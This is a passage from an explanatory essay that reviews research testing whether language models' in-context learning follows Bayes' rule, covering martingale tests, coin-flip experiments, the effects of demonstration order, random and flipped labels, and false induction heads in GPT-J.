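Falck and colleagues used two statistics to check for violations of the martingale property. T₁ compares the average of the values generated early in a continuation with the average of those generated later, so it detects drift. T₂ measures whether a generated value is more closely related to the value right after it than to values further on. A generated head may raise the probability of later heads, but under the martingale property it must raise all of them equally. They computed the same statistics for a true Bayesian predictor and counted a violation when the language model's result fell outside the predictor's 95% interval. The Bayesian predictor needs a prior, but the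 choice made almost no difference. After 50 flips, replacing a uniform prior with a strongly lopsided one moved the interval by about 0.0001, so choosing another reasonable prior can't explain the violations.

After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the interval when generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 more. After 100 normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 showed clear violations when generating 50 more, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. The largest GPT-3 model did better on coin flips than either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, perhaps because the two later models were instruction-tuned.

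The long continuations are a hard test for any model that only approximates Bayes' rule. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues make a similar point and rely mainly on the shorter continuations. The coin results therefore fairly favour the Bayesian account, while the failures on normally distributed numbers are harder to reconcile with it.

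The third statistic, T₃, measures uncertainty. Each continuation implies an estimate of the coin's bias, and T₃ is the interquartile range of those estimates. For a Bayesian predictor, this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. The range shrank at close to this rate for the largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, but more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. If a model counted each observation as a fixed fraction of one, the range would be wider but would shrink at the same rate, so such discounting can't explain the slower shrinkage.

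Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. I think their conclusion is justified for the strict version of the hypothesis and for the models of that time.

The evidence is less informative about approximate Bayesian inference, because the two models that came closest to the martingale property on coin flips also came closest to the right rate of shrinkage.

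Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They object that the earlier tasks were artificial and that sampled continuations measure a model's probabilities only indirectly. They instead used multiple-choice questions and recorded the exact probability of each option while the model repeatedly answered the same question with its previous answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is nearly the reverse of the coin results, in which short continuations were less likely to fail the test. The starting point may explain the difference, because the earlier models began with at least 50 observations and these began with none. When Kim and colleagues put five independently sampled answers into the prompt first, most of the drift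 disappeared.

They interpret the settled probabilities as the model's coherent belief. But on a set of commonsense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked directly and only 50% when its answer came from the settled process without those five extra answers. Additional instructions in the repeated-answer prompt may cause some of this drop in accuracy. Still, a Bayesian predictor's average belief would stay constant throughout, so probabilities that settle after a large move violate that property.

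### How far one more flip moves the prediction

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured models' priors as well as their updates. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, every model tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model the coin's bias had little effect, and it still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. Showing models actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

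Gupta and colleagues studied the updates using sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin didn't fit the models' predictions, but a discounted version fitted better, sometimes almost perfectly. The discounted version multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so γ = 1 is ordinary updating. When γ is below 1, the total weight levels off after many flips at 1 / (1 − γ), which is in effect the number of recent flips the prediction is based on.

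| Model | Best-fitting γ | Effective memory, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Some discounting of earlier flips is reasonable when a coin's bias might change, as this one's did. But a memory of two flips is too short to estimate a coin's bias. After 50 flips, updating without discounting moves the prediction about 2% of the way towards the next outcome, while the instruction-tuned Llama moves 53% of the way.

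Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updates, but their fits make this doubtful. With γ at 0.88, almost none of the prior remains after a few dozen flips, yet predictions for a fair coin keep scattering around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for a Bayesian predictor after 100 flips. The discounted rule has the martingale property, like the predictor that moves a tenth of the way each time. A model could therefore follow this rule and pass the martingale test on short runs of coin flips, even though its predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips.

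Other models err in a different direction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared each prediction with the exact Bayesian one. The smaller models stayed too close to 0.5. The larger ones distinguished the coins better but often overshot towards 0 or 1. Discounting alone wouldn't cause overshooting, because a discounted prediction is right on average. Overshooting also breaks the martingale property, because the flips such a model generates are more lopsided than the real ones and push its next prediction further towards 0 or 1.

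Larger models therefore do better on some measures but not others. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models in five families update more coherently, whereas Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in the Pythia models. In another of Samanta and colleagues' tasks, a model had to identify which of four types of film-goer had given a series of ratings, and then predict that person's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings didn't reliably improve. If one posterior produced both answers, they should improve together. However, the models had only the average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian reference had the full distributions.

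### Invented randomness

When the prompt states the coin's bias, the flips carry no information and the prediction should stay put. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to simulate coins of this kind. Several of the models produced roughly the right share of tails but avoided long runs, as people do when they try to make up random flips. A formula with a five-flip memory reproduced part of the pattern:

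p(tails next) = 2p − share of tails in the last five flips,

where p is the stated probability and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. With p at 0.5 and four tails in the last five flips, the formula gives 0.2. A Bayesian who was unsure of the coin would raise the probability of tails after those flips, and one who was sure would leave it alone. No prior over coins would lower it. A prior that includes people pretending to flip coins might, and such text is surely common in training data, but this is the kind of addition that lets a Bayesian account fit almost anything.

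The same models can also switch abruptly. GPT-3.5 at first judged a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails to be random with high confidence, then judged it non-random with equal confidence after a few more flips. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian model selection, in which the model uses only the most probable hypothesis. They expect averaging over hypotheses to produce gradual change instead. But averaging can look abrupt too, as it did with the swapped film labels. Each flip that fits the pattern has probability 1 under the pattern and 1/2 under randomness, so it doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, the probability of the pattern is 0.20 after 8 flips, 0.51 after 10 and 0.80 after 12. Distinguishing selection from averaging would require checking whether the model's predictions pass through those intermediate values or jump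 over them.

### The same demonstrations in a different order

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested exchangeability more directly by shuffling demonstrations. They put four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders and measured how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 models classified other reviews. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, while others gave about 50%, which is chance. Adding demonstrations raised average accuracy but didn't remove the variation. On some tasks, accuracy varied less with larger models. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation across prompts was only 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

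These differences count against the strict Bayesian account. On a looser account, they could come from what the models learned about order from ordinary text, but then models trained on the same text should tend to do best with the same orders, and they didn't. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. Between the two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings of the orders had a correlation of 0.05. The effect of order therefore looks more like error specific to each network than like the use of something learned from the text. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Correcting for that bias raised accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

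### Where the asymmetry comes from

Circuit explanations give no reason to expect exchangeability. The sequences HTHTHT and HHHTTT each contain three heads and three tails, so a Bayesian with a uniform prior over coins gives heads a probability of 1/2 after either. An induction head looks up what followed the earlier tails, so it predicts heads after the first sequence and tails after the second. This is usually sensible for prose. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports that several open models put the most probability on whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing the attention heads with the strongest induction behaviour substantially reduced this tendency, and removing random attention heads didn't have the same effect.

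*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces an effect of demonstration order to particular heads. With twelve demonstrations, shuffling left the average margin between the labels unchanged, but on half of the individual prompts it shifted the margin by more than one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.73. The heads that read the demonstrations give later ones more weight, with an increase of 0.5 to 0.85 units from the first position to the last. 24 "brake" heads counteract this, and removing them biases the model towards whichever label came last. The model therefore has opposing order biases that roughly cancel on average. If their balance differs between models, that could explain why good orders don't transfer, though this analysis concerns much newer models than GPT-2.

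The heads can favour late demonstrations because the network has information about position. Attention on its own matches tokens by content, so transformers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) hid each demonstration's place in the list from Qwen2.5-7B by restarting the position count at each demonstration, without changing the weights or the text. The variance of the predictions across orderings of the demonstrations fell by a factor of about 21, and the predictions became only slightly worse. In a control task where the first demonstration really did matter, the same change increased the loss more than fivefold.

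They also trained small transformers on coin flips and found practically no order effect in those without positional encoding. They conclude that positional encoding, not the architecture, causes the failure of exchangeability. But the small models pooled their inputs in a way that guarantees order-invariance without the encoding. In an ordinary language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which can convey order even without an encoding.

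### Bayesian on average?

Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference. They argue that the important question is how much worse the model's predictions are than Bayesian ones, and they divide the answer into two parts:

average divergence of a single order from Bayes = divergence of the order-averaged prediction from Bayes + J.

J is never negative, and is zero only when order makes no difference to the predictions. Suppose Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 0.6, while a model gives 0.8 for one order of the evidence and 0.4 for another. The average of the model's two predictions matches Bayes' rule, so the first term is zero. But predictions made from a single order still have an average excess log loss of 0.13 bits, all of it from J.

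Being Bayesian on average over orders is a weak property. For example, a model could ignore everything except the last flip and predict with certainty that the next one will match it. Given 7 heads and 3 tails in every possible order, this model would predict heads for 70% of the orders, so its average prediction would be 0.70, close to the Bayesian 0.67, even though it does not infer the coin's bias. J reveals this failure because the model gives one outcome zero probability and has infinite loss when that outcome occurs. Any defence of the Bayesian account therefore requires J to be small.

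For simple sequences, the models' predictions are close to those of Bayes' rule. After 256 coin flips in a single order, and with a small correction that keeps any probability from reaching zero, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per prediction worse than the Bayesian reference, and the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits worse. But after that many flips, counting heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule, so short sequences are more informative. After four flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the flips, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to raw frequencies, mainly because raw frequencies assign zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts did about as well as the Bayesian reference, as expected, because this is Bayes' rule with a uniform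 prior.

The benefit of averaging over orders varies more in realistic prompts. On 1,200 exam questions with eight demonstrations each, averaging over 16 orders reduced the loss by only 0.0023 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and did not reliably change accuracy. When the prompt instead contained passages of evidence for answering factual questions, averaging over their orders gained 0.104 nats per token with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures support the claim that some models' predictions are only slightly worse for departing from Bayes' rule on some tasks. But the order of the evidence still changes the answer, so the figures don't support the stronger claim that the model weighs its evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

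Chlon and colleagues also examined the models' activations. For independent flips, a Bayesian needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of flips, neither of which depends on order. A linear readout recovers both almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, they copied activations along a small set of directions from a prompt with one count into a prompt with another. At layer 24, this moved the second prompt's prediction 88% of the way to the first's, while random directions had almost no effect. The network therefore uses an order-free summary of the flips, alongside positional information that makes its final prediction depend on their order.

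## Random and flipped labels

A model has more to unlearn with words such as "positive" and "negative" than with coin flips, because it has seen those words used in their ordinary sense throughout its training. An experimenter can make the prompt conflict with that training by changing the labels on the demonstrations. Random labels remove any rule connecting inputs to labels, while flipped labels reverse the ordinary rule.

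### Random labels that seemed harmless

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions, but tested the two largest models on only six of these datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the possible answers. For nearly all the models, random labels reduced performance by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and randomly labelled demonstrations were generally still better than none.

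Other changes reduced performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels worked about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse. So performance seemed to depend on typical inputs, the set of possible answers and the format, but hardly on whether each input had the right label.

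Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels, models may not learn new tasks from demonstrations. The demonstrations would help the model find a task it acquired in training. This conclusion fits Xie and colleagues' theory quite well, since in that theory every token is evidence about the concept. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" point towards sentiment analysis even if half of the labels are wrong.

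But early results already suggested that the pairing of inputs with labels matters. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when the labels were random. Several of the smaller models were also no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

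### What accuracy doesn't show

A Bayesian calculation shows how random labels could have a large effect on a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. Suppose that under ordinary labelling each review gets its expected label with probability 0.9, and that the only rival concept is that the labels are random. Take one demonstration with the expected label and one with the wrong label. The pair has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under ordinary labelling and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under random labelling, so it raises the odds of random labelling by a factor of 2.8. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, then after 16 demonstrations, half of them wrong, they are about 3.5 to 1 in favour of random labelling. The predicted probability of the expected label on the next review drops from 0.90 to 0.59, but accuracy doesn't change because the expected label is still the more likely one for every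 review.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found a loss of this kind. They repeated the random-label experiment with Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, and recorded the probability of each label as well as the top answer. They also tested every number of demonstrations from zero up to as many as fitted in the prompt. This took no extra computation, because a language model predicts every token of its prompt from the tokens before it. A single pass over a list of demonstrations therefore gives the model's prediction for the first label, for the second label given the first demonstration, and so on.

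When a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse. Llama 2 70B did worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews, its average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct label by 0.6. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and was greater in larger models. Min and colleagues measured only the top answers, mostly used 16 demonstrations, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. These differences are probably enough to explain why they found so little effect from random labels.

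Kossen and colleagues then used a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of them collected private messages they had sent each other, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. Llama 2 models of every size did better than chance, and the larger ones did best. A model may well have a general concept of telling two writers apart, but it still has to learn from the prompt how these two write, which finding a known task can't explain.

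When Kossen and colleagues consistently flipped the labels, the models learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the difference levelled off as demonstrations were added. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but eventually made no further difference. The models learned the arbitrary labels A and B equally easily whichever label stood for which class. They learned them faster than flipped labels and more slowly than ordinary ones, as one would expect from a prior that favours the ordinary meaning.

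The levelling-off is harder for the Bayesian account to explain, because under Bayes' rule enough demonstrations should make a model as sure of the flipped labels as it was of the ordinary ones. The account could explain it by assuming that older demonstrations lose influence while the prior does not. For example, if only the last eight demonstrations count and each doubles the odds of the flipped task, they can multiply its prior odds by at most 256. Prior odds of 1 to 100 would then level off at about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 0.72.

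Fading of earlier demonstrations would also fit a result from Kossen and colleagues, who gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, with the ordinary ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models favoured whichever rule they had seen last. But the discounting that fitted the coin-flip predictions won't produce a plateau here, because it weakens the prior along with the old evidence. A Bayesian explanation would need the model to forget demonstrations but keep its prior, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect that.

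### Flipped labels and model size

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared how language models of different sizes respond to flipped labels. The models came from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM families, which all date from 2022 or earlier, so the findings may not carry over to current models. The prompts contained 16 demonstrations for each label.

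Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels. When every label is flipped, a model that follows the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%, one that ignores them would keep its usual accuracy, and one that guesses would score 50%. A model that is normally 80% accurate would score 20% if it reversed every answer. Scores well below 50% therefore show that the model is following the prompt against the labels' ordinary meaning.

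The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. The accuracy of PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Accuracy changed much less in the smaller models and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with scale.

The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues count them all as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes the conclusion about model size partly circular. OpenAI also hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. The cleanest evidence comes from the three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, because they shared their training data and procedure.

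Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions at all, since even their 7-billion-parameter models responded to flipped labels. Part of the disagreement may come from checking only whether accuracy falls below 50%, because a model that drops from 90% to 60% has changed many of its answers without crossing that line. Size therefore seems likely to affect how readily models flip their predictions, and it seems less likely that models below some size can't do so at all.

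In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar" so that the labels' meaning could not affect accuracy. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance at 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, had opposite effects in the two experiments. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that the tuning improved the models' ability to learn a mapping from the prompt, but strengthened their reliance on the meaning of labels even more. This may depend on the kind of tuning,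 because text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, reversed most of its answers when the labels were flipped.

### Eight demonstrations or many

A later paper, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), claims that small models cannot flip their predictions to match flipped labels at all. It tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one to eight demonstrations in total. The main measure, the semantic override rate, was exactly zero for every model on every task.

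The override rate is zero with flipped demonstrations because of how it is defined. A prediction counts towards it only if it equals both the true label and the flipped label, and with flipped demonstrations those two labels always differ. Even a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would get zero.

Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more informative. The table below shows the percentage of answers on film reviews that match the true labels after different numbers of flipped demonstrations. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, lower accuracy means that more answers follow the flipped labels.

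| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 63.8 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
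| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

After eight demonstrations, the Llama base model gave the flipped label in about 63% of its answers. In every row, accuracy was still falling between four and eight demonstrations. The series stops when most of these models are only partway through switching to the flipped labels, so it can't establish a limit on how far more demonstrations would move them.

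Bigelow and colleagues gave one of the same models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a similar task with more demonstrations. They took the task from Agarwal and colleagues' (2024) work on many-shot prompting, which uses dozens or hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt. The model had to label financial news sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels rotated so that each took another's place. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the rotated label and found that the model came to prefer it, but needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona.

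The scoring explains the zero, and the number of demonstrations probably explains most of the remaining difference. The label words are a less likely explanation, because both experiments used labels with an ordinary sentiment meaning. But the prompts differed in other ways, and Krishna Kumar's kept an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which conflicts with the flipped demonstrations below it. Neither experiment varied the instruction and the number of demonstrations separately, so we don't know how much the instruction contributed.

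When a task needs labels with unusual meanings, Krishna Kumar recommends going beyond prompting, with symbol tuning as one option. Symbol tuning further trains a model on demonstrations whose labels are arbitrary symbols. The symbols' meanings don't help, so the model has to infer from the prompt which inputs go with which label. Wei and colleagues' "foo" and "bar" test is similar, but doesn't train the model on such prompts. One would expect symbol tuning to make models more likely to follow flipped labels, whereas Flan-PaLM's training on ordinary labels made it less likely to. Implicit Bayesian inference could explain the expected increase as a weaker prior for the ordinary meaning, and a circuit-level account could explain it as stronger copying from the demonstrations.

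### Fourteen demonstrations

Bayes' rule can explain why flipping depends on the number of demonstrations. Suppose that the flipped task starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 against the ordinary one, and that each flipped demonstration is twice as likely under the flipped task as under the ordinary one. After n demonstrations, the odds are 2ⁿ to 10,000. At eight demonstrations, the flipped task has a probability of only 0.025, so an experimenter who stopped there would see almost no flipping. The flipped task first becomes the more likely one at 14 demonstrations, when the odds are 16,384 to 10,000, and its probability reaches 0.99 at 20. The same model could therefore seem unable to follow flipped labels with eight demonstrations but follow them consistently with the 32 that Wei and colleagues used.

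Model size provides a more demanding test. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger priors about what labels mean, which would make those priors harder to override. If size changed nothing else, a Bayesian should have predicted that larger models would flip later, but in the experiment they flipped earlier.

One Bayesian answer is that larger models also get more evidence from each demonstration. Suppose a model correctly identifies a review's sentiment, with confidence p. A flipped label on that review has probability 1 − p under the ordinary task and p under the flipped one, so it multiplies the odds of the flipped task by p / (1 − p). For a weaker model with p at 2/3, each demonstration doubles the odds, and the model needs the 14 demonstrations above. A stronger model with p at 0.9 needs only five, because each one multiplies the odds by nine. Even if the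 stronger model's prior is a hundred times more extreme, at 1 to 1,000,000, it needs only seven. Misread reviews count as evidence for the ordinary task, which delays the weaker model further. The same reasoning explains why random labels hurt larger models more, since a model that is confident about a review's sentiment can better detect that the label is wrong.

I find this explanation plausible, but it came after the result. If larger models had flipped later, a Bayesian could have said that the prior grows with size faster than the evidence does. Bigelow and colleagues fit the prior odds and the strength of the evidence separately for each language model and dataset pair, so their Bayesian model would have matched a size effect in either direction. On the flipped financial sentences, their predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.96 with the language model's behaviour.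 This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but not for how a model of another size will behave.

The Bayesian account could still make a testable prediction about model size. An experimenter could measure each model's confidence on reviews without demonstrations, use it to calculate the evidence per demonstration, and use two of the models to estimate how the prior changes with size. These estimates would predict how many flipped demonstrations a third model needs before it follows the flipped labels, with no further parameters to fit. The instruction-tuning results would be a further test, because better performance with "foo" and "bar" as labels suggests stronger evidence per demonstration, while resistance to flipped labels suggests a stronger prior.

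### Heads that copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the components that carry flipped labels from the demonstrations to the model's answer. They studied 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, using 14 classification datasets. In their main set-up, they consistently gave each class the label of another class. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the false label that the demonstrations gave the class about twice as often as it had at the start, so it was copying and not just making more random errors.

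To see where in the network this happens, Halawi and colleagues used a method known as the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as though the later layers didn't exist. The result is a set of label probabilities for each depth. (They also corrected for a model's general preference for one label over another.)

Accuracy was similar with correct and flipped demonstrations at early layers, then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct demonstrations and to fall with flipped ones, so the model's answers with flipped demonstrations were more accurate halfway through the network than at the end.

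Halawi and colleagues then removed the attention heads, the MLPs or both from the later layers of three models to find out which components were responsible. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, with flipped demonstrations.

| Model | Complete | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
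| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads improved accuracy with incorrect demonstrations as much as removing the late layers did, and it lowered accuracy by only about one point when the demonstrations were correct. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, removing the late heads didn't help, so the evidence for the late heads' role comes mainly from GPT-J.

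Halawi and colleagues then searched GPT-J for individual heads that do what an induction head does, but match inputs by class instead of by token. Faced with a new vegetable, for example, such a head would attend to the labels that followed earlier vegetables and raise the score of those labels. If the labels are false, the head promotes a false answer, and for this reason they call it a false induction head. They ranked the heads by

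score = A(same class) − A(other classes) / (number of labels − 1),

where A(same class) is the attention a head pays, from the new input, to the labels of earlier inputs in the same class, and A(other classes) is the attention it pays to the remaining labels. With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of the matching class and 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.5. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores zero.

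Halawi and colleagues calculated the scores on a toy dataset of everyday objects with false labels, such as a beet labelled as a sport. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. They then chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and flipped demonstrations, and accuracy with correct demonstrations fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap.

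This is stronger evidence than many circuit studies have, because the selection didn't guarantee the result. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads for where they attend, not for their effect on the answer, using a dataset that wasn't in the test. As a separate check, they read out each head's output with the logit lens. On the toy dataset, the five heads favoured the false label over the correct one by 6.5 units on average, compared with about zero for random sets of heads. The readout rescales each head's output first, so this figure shows which label the heads promote but not how strongly.

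Removing the five heads left more than 60% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that setting a head's output to zero disrupts the network in ways that hide part of the benefit. They propose using the head's average output instead of zero in future work. The benefit varied between datasets. With only half of the labels flipped, the same ablation closed an average of 15% of the gap. It closed 66% on lines of poetry but slightly widened the gap on a hate speech dataset.

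The five heads don't explain the effects of size or instruction tuning either. When the labels were flipped, Halawi and colleagues found better answers at an intermediate layer than at the final layer in all 11 models, including small and instruction-tuned ones. This supports Kossen and colleagues' view that small models respond to flipped labels, but it doesn't explain why only some models respond enough to reverse their answers. It is also unclear how the network recognises that two inputs belong to the same class, which it has to do before a head can match them.

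### Where the explanations come apart

The head results suggest why the ordinary meaning of labels might always keep some influence. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with A and B, the intermediate layers no longer gave better answers than guessing. The early answer therefore seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words, and the later heads seem to add the demonstrated label. Attention weights sum to one, so a head copies a weighted average of what it attends to. Once nearly all of its attention is on flipped labels, further demonstrations barely change that average. A fixed contribution from ordinary meaning and a bounded one from copying would produce the plateau that Kossen and colleagues observed. Strict Bayesian updating predicts no plateau, and neither does Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which evidence accumulates more slowly but without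 limit.

Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts in which half of the demonstrations had correct labels and half had flipped ones. For a Bayesian learner that considers only the ordinary and flipped tasks, the two halves cancel out, so it should rely on its prior and lose hardly any accuracy. But GPT-J lost 12 points, a little under half of the 28 it lost with all labels flipped. An attention head that averages the labels of similar inputs would produce roughly this result. The Bayesian account can also explain the drop if it adds the concept of random labels, as in the earlier example, so its predictions depend heavily on which concepts it includes.

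Krishna Kumar's four-way task is harder to reconcile with that list. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B sorted news articles into four topics after eight demonstrations with rotated labels. It gave the true label 44% of the time, the rotated label 21% of the time, and one of the other two labels 35% of the time. With correct demonstrations, it made errors of any kind only 14% of the time. A model dividing its probability between the ordinary and rotated mappings would rarely choose a label that is wrong under both. A Bayesian learner could spread its probability over all 24 possible orders of the four labels, but eight demonstrations would rule out most of the orders that produce these other answers. It seems more likely that the rotated labels disrupted the model's ordinary classification before it had learned a replacement.

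A cleaner test would leave one class out of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations label sports as "animal" and animals as "vegetable" but include no vegetables, and the model must then label a carrot. If each class has its own label, only "sport" is left, so a model that has inferred the rotation should answer "sport". A false induction head would have no earlier vegetable whose label it could copy, so a model that depends on such heads should still label the carrot "vegetable".

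## Which attention heads carry a task from examples to answer

The heads that Halawi and colleagues found copy a label that is already in the prompt. Naming a word's opposite or translating it requires an answer that no demonstration contains, so some other mechanism must carry the task to the position where the model forms its answer. Researchers first proposed that induction heads do this too, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. After later experiments, they attributed most of this role to a different group of heads, those that supply function vectors.

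### Induction heads and the fall in loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text, rather than by its accuracy on demonstrated tasks. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The more a model benefits from context, the lower its loss at the 500th token should be relative to the 50th.

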